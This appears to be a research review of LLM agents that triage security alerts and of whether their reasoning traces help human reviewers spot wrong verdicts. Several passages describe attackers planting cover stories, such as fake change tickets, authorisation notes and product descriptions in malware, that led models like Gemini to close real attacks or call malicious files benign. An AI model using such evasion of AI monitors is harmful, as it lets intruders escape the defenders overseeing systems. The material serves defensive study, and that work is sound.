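Most benchmarks for security agents do not test this premise. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by the security vendor Legion Security. Its simulator generates the records of an invented company and inserts one of 74 attack scenarios written by a security expert. The agent receives a short alert and must trace the attack through about 600,000 events at a healthcare company, or more than two million at a second company. The researchers tested five agent designs with GPT-5.5, ranging from a simple loop of reasoning and searching to a coordinator with a team of specialist agents.

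The agents' reports were scored on indicators, such as the internet addresses and domains that the attack used. Recall, the share of true indicators that the agents reported, was 0.82 to 0.88 depending on the design. Precision, the share of reported indicators that belonged to the attack, was 0.61 to 0.72, so roughly three or four in every ten did not.

The simulator also adds distractors, which are innocent events that look hostile, such as employees travelling, working late, copying files in bulk or mistyping their passwords. An agent that falls for one accuses an innocent employee. Planted evidence, by contrast, makes a hostile event look innocent, so an agent that believes a planted ticket lets an intruder stay. Tripling the number of distractors had little effect on the one design tested this way, lowering precision from 0.69 to 0.67 and recall from 0.88 to 0.87. That is reassuring about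 noise, but the test did not measure the effect of planted evidence. The scoring also covers what an agent finds, not whether it would close the case.

LEGION's closest match to the administrator's login is theft by insiders who use their own valid accounts. When a departing employee downloaded large numbers of files, the agents reached 52% to 72% of the conclusions a competent investigator should reach, compared with 91% to 96% across the whole benchmark. Agents evidently do worse when every individual record looks legitimate, but nobody in those scenarios had supplied a false explanation.

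#### Cover stories in simulated alerts

Two other experiments tested false explanations directly. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large organisation modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Detection software raises the alerts, and a language model reads each one along with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the accounts and machines involved. If the model labels the alert "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes. The model is instructed to treat every field as untrusted data.

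A second model played the intruder. It wrote text for fields that the attacker would legitimately fill in, saw only the verdict, and tried again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a note that an operations team had authorised the activity, or a ticket number given as justification. When Canale added instructions addressed to the model instead, they almost never changed a verdict.

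Both models wrongly closed some attacks without any planted text. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, cheap model, closed 19 of 46. Planted cover stories led it to close 22% of the remaining 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts, which raised its total to about 34. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text. One cover story led it to close 17% of the remaining 24, which raised its total to about eight, and further attempts added nothing.

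The first-attempt figures are more realistic, because an intruder rarely learns what verdict the defender's model has reached. The numbers are small, the organisation is simulated and the paper is a preprint by one researcher. Still, this is very nearly the situation in premise 2, because the model accepted some false explanations despite a general warning about its evidence. Canale writes that "'Treat every field as data' does not stop content that is data."

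#### Cover stories in malicious programs

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a different task, judging whether a program is malicious from its contents without running it. They started with 50 malicious Windows programs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called 35 of them malicious. They then added text to each file that falsely presented it as a legitimate product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The text did not change how the programs behaved, and the model could still see the suspicious features.

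Gemini 2.5 Pro now called 30 of the 35 benign. Text that simply ordered the model to change its verdict turned none of the 35 benign. The researchers fixed the cover story in advance and allowed one attempt per file, so these results don't depend on an intruder being able to see the verdicts.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the same 35 files benign. However, GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71% of them below malicious, and Claude 43%, usually as "suspicious". These percentages overstate the effect of the story, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts. Of the 25 files that GPT-5.5 Pro rated below malicious, it had already rated at least nine "suspicious" before the change.

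So premise 2 was true of one model on this task and mostly false of two others. Where Claude kept its "malicious" verdict, its reasoning often treated the cover story as a warning sign. It noted that real products rarely contain text excusing their own behaviour, and compared the program's functions with those of the product it was presented as. Contrary to premise 2, this reasoning gave the cover story less weight because of where it came from.

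It may be harder to apply to the administrator's login, though. Programs don't normally contain an explanation of why they are harmless, but change tickets are supposed to explain logins, and most of them are genuine. A model that treated every ticket as a warning sign would flag nearly all planned work. It couldn't identify a well-made fake from the content alone, so it would have to check who filed the ticket.

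#### What a warning does

Models respond to information about a source. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, tested this with multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and confidently without help. They added a misleading clue to the prompt and varied only how they introduced it. Averaged over three models, the clue overturned 50% of the correct answers when the prompt attributed it to an external tool, but 19% when the prompt also warned that tools can be wrong. It overturned 69% when the prompt presented it as something the model might have overlooked in its earlier reasoning.

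The overall rates are high because the researchers deliberately built the clues from reasoning that had already misled a model on the same questions. The differences between the rates matter more. The models gave false claims plenty of weight by default, but gave the same claims much less when the prompt cast doubt on their source.

Choi and colleagues tried the equivalent for malicious programs. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the attacker controls the text and descriptive details in a file, and that any claims there about the file need verification. With this warning, the model judged 15 of the 35 malicious files benign, down from 29 without it. (The figure without the warning is one lower than in the main experiment because the researchers ran the model again.) This is a useful improvement, but the model still misjudged more than 40% of the files.

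These results support a weaker version of premise 2. Models can discount doubtful evidence, and some do so without prompting, but none of the tests justifies relying on this. A general warning is of limited use in an investigation because it applies equally to the genuine ticket and the false one. To tell them apart, the model needs specific evidence, such as a record showing that the suspect account filed the ticket. If the investigator never looks for that record, reasoning more carefully about the ticket's text won't supply it.

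### Premise 3: how the result looks to a reader

A wrong verdict is much less dangerous if the report makes its weak point obvious. If the report on the administrator's login said that the only sign of planned work was a ticket filed by the same account twenty minutes earlier, most reviewers would want to know more. The laundered version presents the ticket and the approved tool as two findings that agree, and doesn't mention that one person may have chosen both. Readers may then assume the findings are independent, even if the report doesn't say so.

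Some of the evidence for this premise comes from the parts of the wrong reports that are correct. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the misled model followed its instructions and gave a well-structured trace that took account of the suspicious features. In Canale's ordinary triage runs, without cover stories, the answers cited only events that were in the evidence, although the models closed many real attacks. A reviewer who checked that every cited event existed would have found nothing wrong. That check catches invented evidence, a known weakness of language models, but planted evidence passes because it exists.

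A model's confidence doesn't help much in spotting wrong answers either. Zhao and colleagues collected 13,390 traces in which models answered questions using a calculator-like programming tool or a Wikipedia search, and 5,725 of them ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5 labelled how the evidence in each trace related to the answer. In 37% of the wrong traces, the evidence appeared to support the wrong answer. In another 3,514, it contradicted the answer or was irrelevant to it, which should have left the model unsure. Yet in 98% of those 3,514 traces, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8.

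The model's high confidence gives a reader almost no new reason to think it is right. Even if every correct trace were highly confident, high confidence would be only 1.02 times as common among correct traces as among wrong ones of this kind (a likelihood ratio of 100% divided by 98%).

The 98% may not hold for security reports, because the questions came from academic benchmarks, the models were small enough to run on two graphics cards, and nobody had planted the evidence. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each answer option, which a reader never sees. When three experts read a sample of 240 wrong traces, they judged only 45% to be confidently wrong. The confidence a reader can see may therefore be more informative than the internal figure suggests.

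*Agentic Cloud Decoys* also warns that false findings could reach an analyst through a system "trusted precisely because its other outputs are well grounded". The paper presents this as a risk, not something it measured, and whether analysts extend trust in this way is a question for premise 4.

Premise 3 is the least directly tested of the three. Choi and colleagues scored verdicts and confidence, but not whether the explanation told its reader which statements came from the file's author. Whether the premise holds also depends partly on how reports are designed. An organisation could make it false for its own reports by requiring the source of every item to appear beside it, provided someone had identified the sources correctly.

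### Whether a structured workflow protects the verdict

The best objection to this argument is that structure works. If an orderly investigation reaches the right verdict more often than a quick guess, reviewers have good reason to trust it. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a study from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports striking figures that support this objection.

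The researchers took two half-hour sets of logs involving the same web server, one from a period when an attacker was scanning it and guessing passwords, and one from a quiet period. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". In the simple version of the task, a model received the alert and an overview of the network logs, with event counts and the most frequent alerts and addresses, and gave a verdict. In the structured version, the model first chose searches from a short menu, and software ran them on the network logs and other system logs. The model then summarised the results in a second step and gave a verdict in a third. If the evidence was inconclusive, it could repeat these steps once. The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on each set of logs in each version, so every column below covers 400 runs.

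| Verdict | Attack, simple version | Attack, structured version | Quiet period, simple version | Quiet period, structured version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 370 | 0 | 2 |
| Benign | 136 | 7 | 177 | 226 |
| Uncertain | 264 | 23 | 223 | 172 |

The workflow raised the detection rate from 0% to 93%. It also cut wrong benign verdicts from 136 to 7, which matters even more for false closures. On these figures, anyone who trusted the structured version over the simple one would have been right.

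The reason for the improvement is less clear. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* reported that both versions had "the same alert and the same data", but according to the paper, the simple version had no access to the detailed logs. In the example that Eilertsen and colleagues print, the decisive fact is 286 failed logins to one account, which a model with only the overview could not look up. About two-thirds of the simple version's answers during the attack were "uncertain", which was reasonable given how little evidence it had. The experiment shows that searching the logs helps, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the division into steps, because the structured version had both the steps and the evidence.

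LEGION comes closer to separating the effect of the reasoning format from that of access to evidence, since its agents could all search the same records. With GPT-5.5, requiring the agent to write out its reasoning before every search raised precision from 0.64 to 0.69 and left recall almost unchanged. When Amouyal and colleagues tested the same two designs on four other models, with fewer runs, the requirement lowered precision for three and raised it for one. When agents have the same access to evidence, a stricter reasoning format seems to make a modest and inconsistent difference.

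The Oslo experiment also used a single attack, repeated many times, and nobody had arranged the logs to mislead the investigator. Eilertsen and colleagues list manipulation of the model as a problem for later work. Their attacker left hundreds of clearly visible failed logins, so a better search was bound to lead towards the truth.

An intruder who chooses some of the evidence can use the same ability to mislead the investigation. In the administrator's case, a model given only the alert would have no explanation for the unfamiliar machine and might well return "uncertain", which sends the case to a person. A model with a full workflow would search for planned work, find the ticket, match it to the tool and return "benign". The more thorough investigation would do worse because it would find what the intruder had left. This is an inference from how the workflow operates. None of these experiments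 tests it directly by giving the same planted evidence to investigators with and without a structured workflow.

Canale's results suggest that some kinds of structure would withstand cover stories, such as a fixed rule that let the model close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. With this rule, the rate at which cover stories succeeded against flash-lite within eight attempts fell from 56% to 30%, and the rate for Gemini 4 fell from 17% to 8%.

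A complete pipeline did better. It linked related accounts and machines, so one attack usually raised several alerts, and it sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model. Of the 127 attacks the pipeline detected, 102 would have reached an analyst regardless of the model's output. The simulated intruder tried to hide seven of the remaining 25 with cover stories and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed two alerts that contained planted text, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the intruder couldn't reach.

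Seven attacks are too few to show that the design is safe. In three new simulations Gemini 4 lost four attacks without any cover story, and the pipeline detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that its rules had not been tuned for. But the protection came from limiting what the model could decide and keeping evidence outside the intruder's control. Neither measure makes the model's reasoning more orderly, so a reviewer looking at a tidy chain of steps or a full matrix can't tell whether the system behind it had them.

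The reviewer's own experience can't show whether a verdict is sound either. A security centre judges a structured investigator's reliability by how its verdicts turn out, but when the investigator wrongly closes an alert, nobody complains and the alert stays in the records as correctly handled. The centre's trust is therefore partly earned, but it also rests on successful intrusions that were recorded as correct verdicts.

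## Whether reasoning traces help people spot wrong answers

If the staff of a security centre never find out which of their benign verdicts were wrong, they have to catch the errors at review. A reasoning trace could help the reviewer by exposing a weak step. It could also make the reviewer more willing to approve whatever the model concluded, as expected under premise 4 of the laundering argument. Experiments that compare ways of showing a model's reasoning mostly use exam questions and puzzles, because the researchers need to know the right answers.

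### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in defining it as a strategy for deciding with incomplete information. Reliance is what people do. A reviewer who accepts a benign verdict relies on it, even if she has doubts and accepts it only because she has run out of time. Discrimination is the ability to accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones, and a reviewer with a lot of trust can have very little of it.

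These invented figures show how a display can change reliance and leave discrimination where it was.

| Effect of the display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Right judgments if half the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer alone) | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
| People become more trusting | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 55% |
| People become more suspicious | 45% | 35% | 10 points | 55% |
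| People tell the answers apart better | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% |

An experiment has to report both how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Measuring only the first rate would favor a display that makes people more trusting, and measuring only the second would favor one that makes them more suspicious, though neither display helps them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

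The effect of a display also depends on how often the model is right. If 95% of its answers were correct, the display that makes people more trusting would raise the share of right judgments from 59.5% to 73%, because most of the extra answers people accepted would be correct. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the general point that when an AI is more accurate than its user, accepting more of its advice can improve results even if the user is poor at recognising its mistakes. This offers a security centre little reassurance, because with the same display reviewers would accept 65% of wrong benign verdicts, up from 50%.

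Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for yes-or-no judgments, separates the two effects:

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of correct answers a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers they accept. Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the person tells correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion measures how readily they accept answers, with a lower value meaning more readily. In the table's invented data, sensitivity is 0.25 with the answer alone, 0.29 when people become more trusting and 0.78 when they get better at telling the answers apart.

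*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an experiment where 290 people decided whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, and others had advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The criterion was 0.34 lower among people who received a recommendation with an explanation than among those who had no help, and 0.19 lower among those who received only the recommendation. None of the forms of advice significantly affected sensitivity. The criterion here measures how readily people said that a theme was present, which is not quite the same as how readily they accepted the AI's advice. Still, the results show that advice can change how much evidence people require without making them noticeably better at the task.

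### Five ways of presenting the same kind of answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both acceptance rates for several kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves to check the answer. A reviewer who hasn't worked a case is in a similar position, except that she can open the original records.

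Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that makes its full reasoning trace available. Four were correct and four were wrong. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other half varied. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. A second group also saw the reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace written by another model. The other two groups saw explanations that a model had written after the answer was fixed. A one-sided explanation argued that the answer was correct. A two-sided explanation gave reasons it might be correct and reasons it might be wrong.

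| What participants saw with the problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
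| Answer and two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support either claim about traces. People who saw the trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, and people who saw the answer alone accepted 54.2%. Acceptance of correct answers rose with the trace, so the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers more than tripled. That gap was as wide with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. The sensitivity scores calculated from these rates were 0.57 for the trace, 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.16 for the answer alone.

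The paper also defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. According to its introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but in its table, false trust is highest when participants saw only the answer. In a footnote, the researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. But this implies that the explanations, including the traces, gave people useful information for judging answers.

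Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by just under four points. This increase fits the paper's claims about persuasion, but it amounts to about four judgments.

The experiment is too small to settle much, and the results section contains no significance tests. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 5 points for each acceptance rate and 7 points for the difference between two groups. The two-sided explanation lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten. The trace widened the gap by 14.8 points, about one and a half standard errors, which could also be chance. The clearest difference between the trace and the answer alone is that participants accepted more correct answers with the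 trace, by a little over two standard errors. But that is one of many comparisons, and these calculations treat each judgment as independent, although every participant made eight.

So the study isn't evidence that traces either help or hinder people in spotting wrong answers. Other work gives more support to the worry that they hinder. Palod and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the AI was right, and Kim and colleagues (2025), who found the same for explanations from language models.

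#### What the two-sided explanation contained

A model wrote each two-sided explanation with a limit of 250 words per side, without being told whether the answer was right. In the paper's printed example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that a solver could have made, such as a sign error partway through, but did not identify any that R1 had made. A model can write that kind of objection to any answer. Such objections may still remind readers that a fluent solution can be wrong, but readers who saw the same generic doubts every time would probably learn to skip them. The value of two-sided explanations in security review depends partly on whether their objections can be more specific.

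#### People who knew the subject

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or couldn't solve the problem. When they thought they might find it, they judged 47.4% of answers correctly with the answer alone, which is slightly below chance. They judged 61.7% correctly with the trace and 64.0% with the two-sided explanation, but the summary helped little, at 51.8%. When they couldn't solve the problem, they judged 46.7% correctly with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation.

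The ranking was different among people who said they knew the solution. They were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 79.2% with the summary, but 63.6% with the full trace and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. The long explanations may have led some of them to abandon a correct view. The difference is just as likely to be noise, since these figures split a small sample into even smaller groups based on what participants said they knew.

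#### Traces that seemed helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. This is odd because R1 produced the traces while solving the problems, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after being given the answers and told to defend them. People's sense of understanding R1 evidently didn't depend on seeing R1's own work.

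When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. Separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Participant's view of the trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
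|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 89% | about 84% | about 5 points |
| Not helpful | about 53% | about 22% | about 30 points |

Nearly all of the trace's apparent benefit therefore came from cases where the reader found it unhelpful. People who found a trace helpful accepted almost every answer, including roughly 43 of 51 wrong ones. Those who found it unhelpful were more selective, and somewhat more of the answers they saw were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a weak sign that the answer was wrong.

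People rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer, rather than the other way around. Still, people who felt they understood the reasoning were more likely to accept the answer, and that feeling was almost useless for telling whether the answer was right.

### More trust, and no more right answers

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) measured trust directly in a much larger experiment, with 570 people recruited in the United States and data from 559 analysed. Participants worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admissions test, with an AI chatbot open beside the questions. The researchers had registered in advance their hypotheses that reasoning traces would raise both trust and scores.

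One group saw only the chatbot's answer to each problem. A second group saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third saw the full trace first and could then press a button to see the answer. In every group, the chatbot's answers were right on five of the ten problems, so anyone who copied them all would have scored five.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
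| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and enjoyable the experience was, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Participants rated their confidence in each of their own answers. In the answer-only group, they were 6.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. The gap was 6.2 points in the summary group and 4.7 points in the full-trace group, and chance could explain the differences between groups.

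The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. The summary raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect but unlikely to be chance. Scores hardly differed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 problems worse to 0.2 better, so the summary can't have helped much on average. However, only the summary group rated the usefulness of the reasoning after every problem, and they took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group. The extra attention to the reasoning may have contributed to the higher trust.

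Scores were 0.54 standard deviations lower with full traces than with the answer alone, but the traces may not account for the whole gap. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. They chose problems on which the two models had the same score, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote or how well they answered follow-up questions. Either of these could have lowered the scores, as could hiding the answer behind a button.

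Copying the chatbot would have earned five, so a score of about six shows that people corrected some of its mistakes. It doesn't show how many wrong answers they accepted. Because half the chatbot's answers were wrong, scores would have stayed roughly level if the summary had made people accept more correct and more wrong answers in equal measure, as in the invented example. The results fit that pattern, but they would also fit if people liked the summary and otherwise ignored it.

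Participants' descriptions suggest that they used the chatbot in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% treated it as their main source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. In the summary group, 28% treated the chatbot as their main source and 29% worked out their own answer first.

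By contrast, a small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), found that a model's step-by-step explanations raised people's accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. It gave 20 volunteers 12 questions about how trustworthy a party was, with and without the explanations. If the explanations are usually right, the accuracy gain is useful, but people can get it by following them without becoming better at noticing the wrong ones.

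### Finding a faulty step

Traces might be more useful for locating a mistake than for judging a whole answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with six formats and 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 produced all the material, which covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. They then inserted a single error into some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted an earlier statement. Participants had to pick the faulty step or say that there wasn't one.

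| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | Reported an error in a sound trace | Found the inserted error | Willingness to rely on it, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a vote among five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
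| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise a mismatch between the formats people prefer and the formats that help them. The best evidence is that people found 57% of the inserted errors in the plan format, compared with 95% in plain step-by-step reasoning, which is a large difference even for a small study. But the evidence about preference is weak, because the plan beat plain reasoning by only 13 votes to 11. The format that used a series of smaller questions was as popular as plain reasoning and nearly as good for finding errors.

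The paper also emphasizes the errors that people reported in sound traces. Each participant saw one trace in each format for this task, so every format had about 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty traces. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to 2 and 5 mistaken reports out of 26, and a difference of three reports is weak evidence for a conclusion.

More structure didn't reliably make errors easier to find, and it sometimes seems to have made them harder to find. This is evidence against assuming that an elaborate report is easier to check. However, none of the six formats in the study was a hypothesis matrix, and people found the most errors in the format they were most willing to rely on.

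Interactive displays may help people spot errors better than plain text does. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Those who read ordinary step-by-step text detected 73.5% of errors. Those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram, with arrows linking each quantity to the next, detected 85.6% and were about seven seconds faster per problem. Participants had to name the faulty step, which makes lucky guesses less likely. However, the solutions came from a pool of 450 faulty ones and only 50 sound ones, so suspicion was nearly always justified. Security reviewers see mostly sound verdicts, with an occasional wrong one.

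*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divided traces into self-contained steps that readers can check and correct separately. Users rated these traces more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones. Such ratings bear on whether people will use a tool, but given the results on helpfulness above, they are weak evidence that people will catch more mistakes with it.

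A reader who finds every faulty step may still misjudge the answer, because correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer. For *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained models on question-answering traces that they could check step by step. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect traces didn't necessarily make the answers worse. These were specially trained models, so the 28% figure is weak evidence about any commercial product.

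### When every step is correct

In all of the error-finding experiments, the text contained a mistake that a careful reader could find. The trace for the administrator's login contains no such mistake, because it describes the planted ticket accurately. Even if traces help people catch a model's own errors, as the wider gap in the exam experiment may indicate, there is no reason to expect them to help people detect planted evidence.

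There is fairly good evidence that showing reasoning raises trust. Fernandes and colleagues found a small effect in a large experiment that used the same model in both conditions. The evidence that showing reasoning makes people worse at rejecting wrong answers is much weaker, and the study that claims this most directly doesn't show it. Premise 4 therefore has some support as a claim about attitudes, but it is still unclear how much the extra trust changes a reviewer's decision.

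People accepted 84% of wrong answers when the trace seemed helpful to them, which is the most worrying figure for a false closure. A trace built on planted evidence would probably seem helpful, because the intruder chose the evidence to suggest a simple and consistent explanation.

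## Which features make a wrong explanation convincing

A report on the administrator's login can persuade a reviewer through its evidence, such as the change ticket, or through its presentation. Visible steps, citations, figures, a table, a neutral tone and expressions of certainty all make a report look careful, even when its verdict is wrong. If these features raise trust by themselves, an intruder who plants a ticket benefits from them without extra work.

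### How presentation could affect judgment

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people weigh arguments carefully when they are able and motivated to. Otherwise they rely on cues such as a confident tone or signs of expertise. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) use this model in *When AI Persuades* to explain why the style of an AI's explanation might matter as well as its content.

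Processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, may also make a wrong explanation convincing. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read. A tidy report might seem more accurate for a similar reason, though reaching a security verdict is very different from judging a single coloured sentence.

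A clear explanation can also make people feel they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower once they had tried to explain how the devices worked. Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied the same illusion in people reading AI explanations. The illusion would fit the results of the exam experiment, in which readers who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer.

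The oldest of these studies, published by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz in 1978, tested explanations with no content by having someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. For a small job, saying "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real reason. For a large job, the empty reason was no better than none. Valerie Folkes published a partial replication in 1985. In a 2019 experiment with 30 people, Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations of dietary advice earned about as much trust as real ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites all three studies and reports that false explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation.

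Other experiments found no such benefit. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding explanations to a classifier never raised people's reported trust, whether the explanations were meaningful or random. When the classifier was right 97% of the time, explanations lowered trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, and suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex.

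### Trust in answers that were wrong

Fan and colleagues tested wrong explanations on 205 people recruited from an American university and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard test for language models, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers instructed Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to write explanations defending the given answers in a particular style.

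Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. They also said whether the rating came from the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else.

| Trials | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
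| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Trust averaged about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for correct ones across all trials, so people could tell them apart a little. Most of that difference came from trials where they relied on their own knowledge. In the roughly 65% of trials where they relied on the explanation, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

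The first row of the table shows the study's most striking result, but this is partly due to how the researchers sorted the trials. A participant who recognised a wrong answer would probably say she had relied on her own knowledge, so her low rating would count in the second row. That leaves the first row mostly with trials where the participant had little knowledge to use. The result shows that people without relevant knowledge couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one, which is a weaker finding than if the explanation had overcome what they knew.

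The finding is still relevant to a reviewer who knows little about the system under investigation. The results for hard questions, medicine and business are worse, because people trusted wrong answers more than correct ones. Lack of knowledge would explain why people trusted both equally, but not why they trusted wrong answers more. The style of the explanations might account for this. Fan and colleagues say in one place that correct and wrong answers used the same template, and in another that the explanations for correct answers had no persuasive style. If the second description is right, the comparison reflects differences in style as well as correctness.

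People with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than correct ones, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 points less among people without a degree.

The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added. A wrong answer alone might also have scored 4.5. That rating is only slightly above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and participants never had to accept or reject an answer. The researchers had also removed the explanations that a model judged least trustworthy, which left a more plausible set than a misled model would produce on its own.

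#### Adding an argument to a wrong answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made the comparison missing from Fan's study. They gave psychology students questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then let them reconsider five of their answers with advice from an AI assistant. In one experiment, with 420 students after exclusions, some discussed each question with the assistant for up to five minutes, and others saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, the assistant always contradicted a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%.

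Conversation was substantially more persuasive than the single line, so an argument can make a wrong answer more convincing, even to people who start out confident and right. A written report might have a smaller effect because it can't respond to each objection as an assistant in a conversation can.

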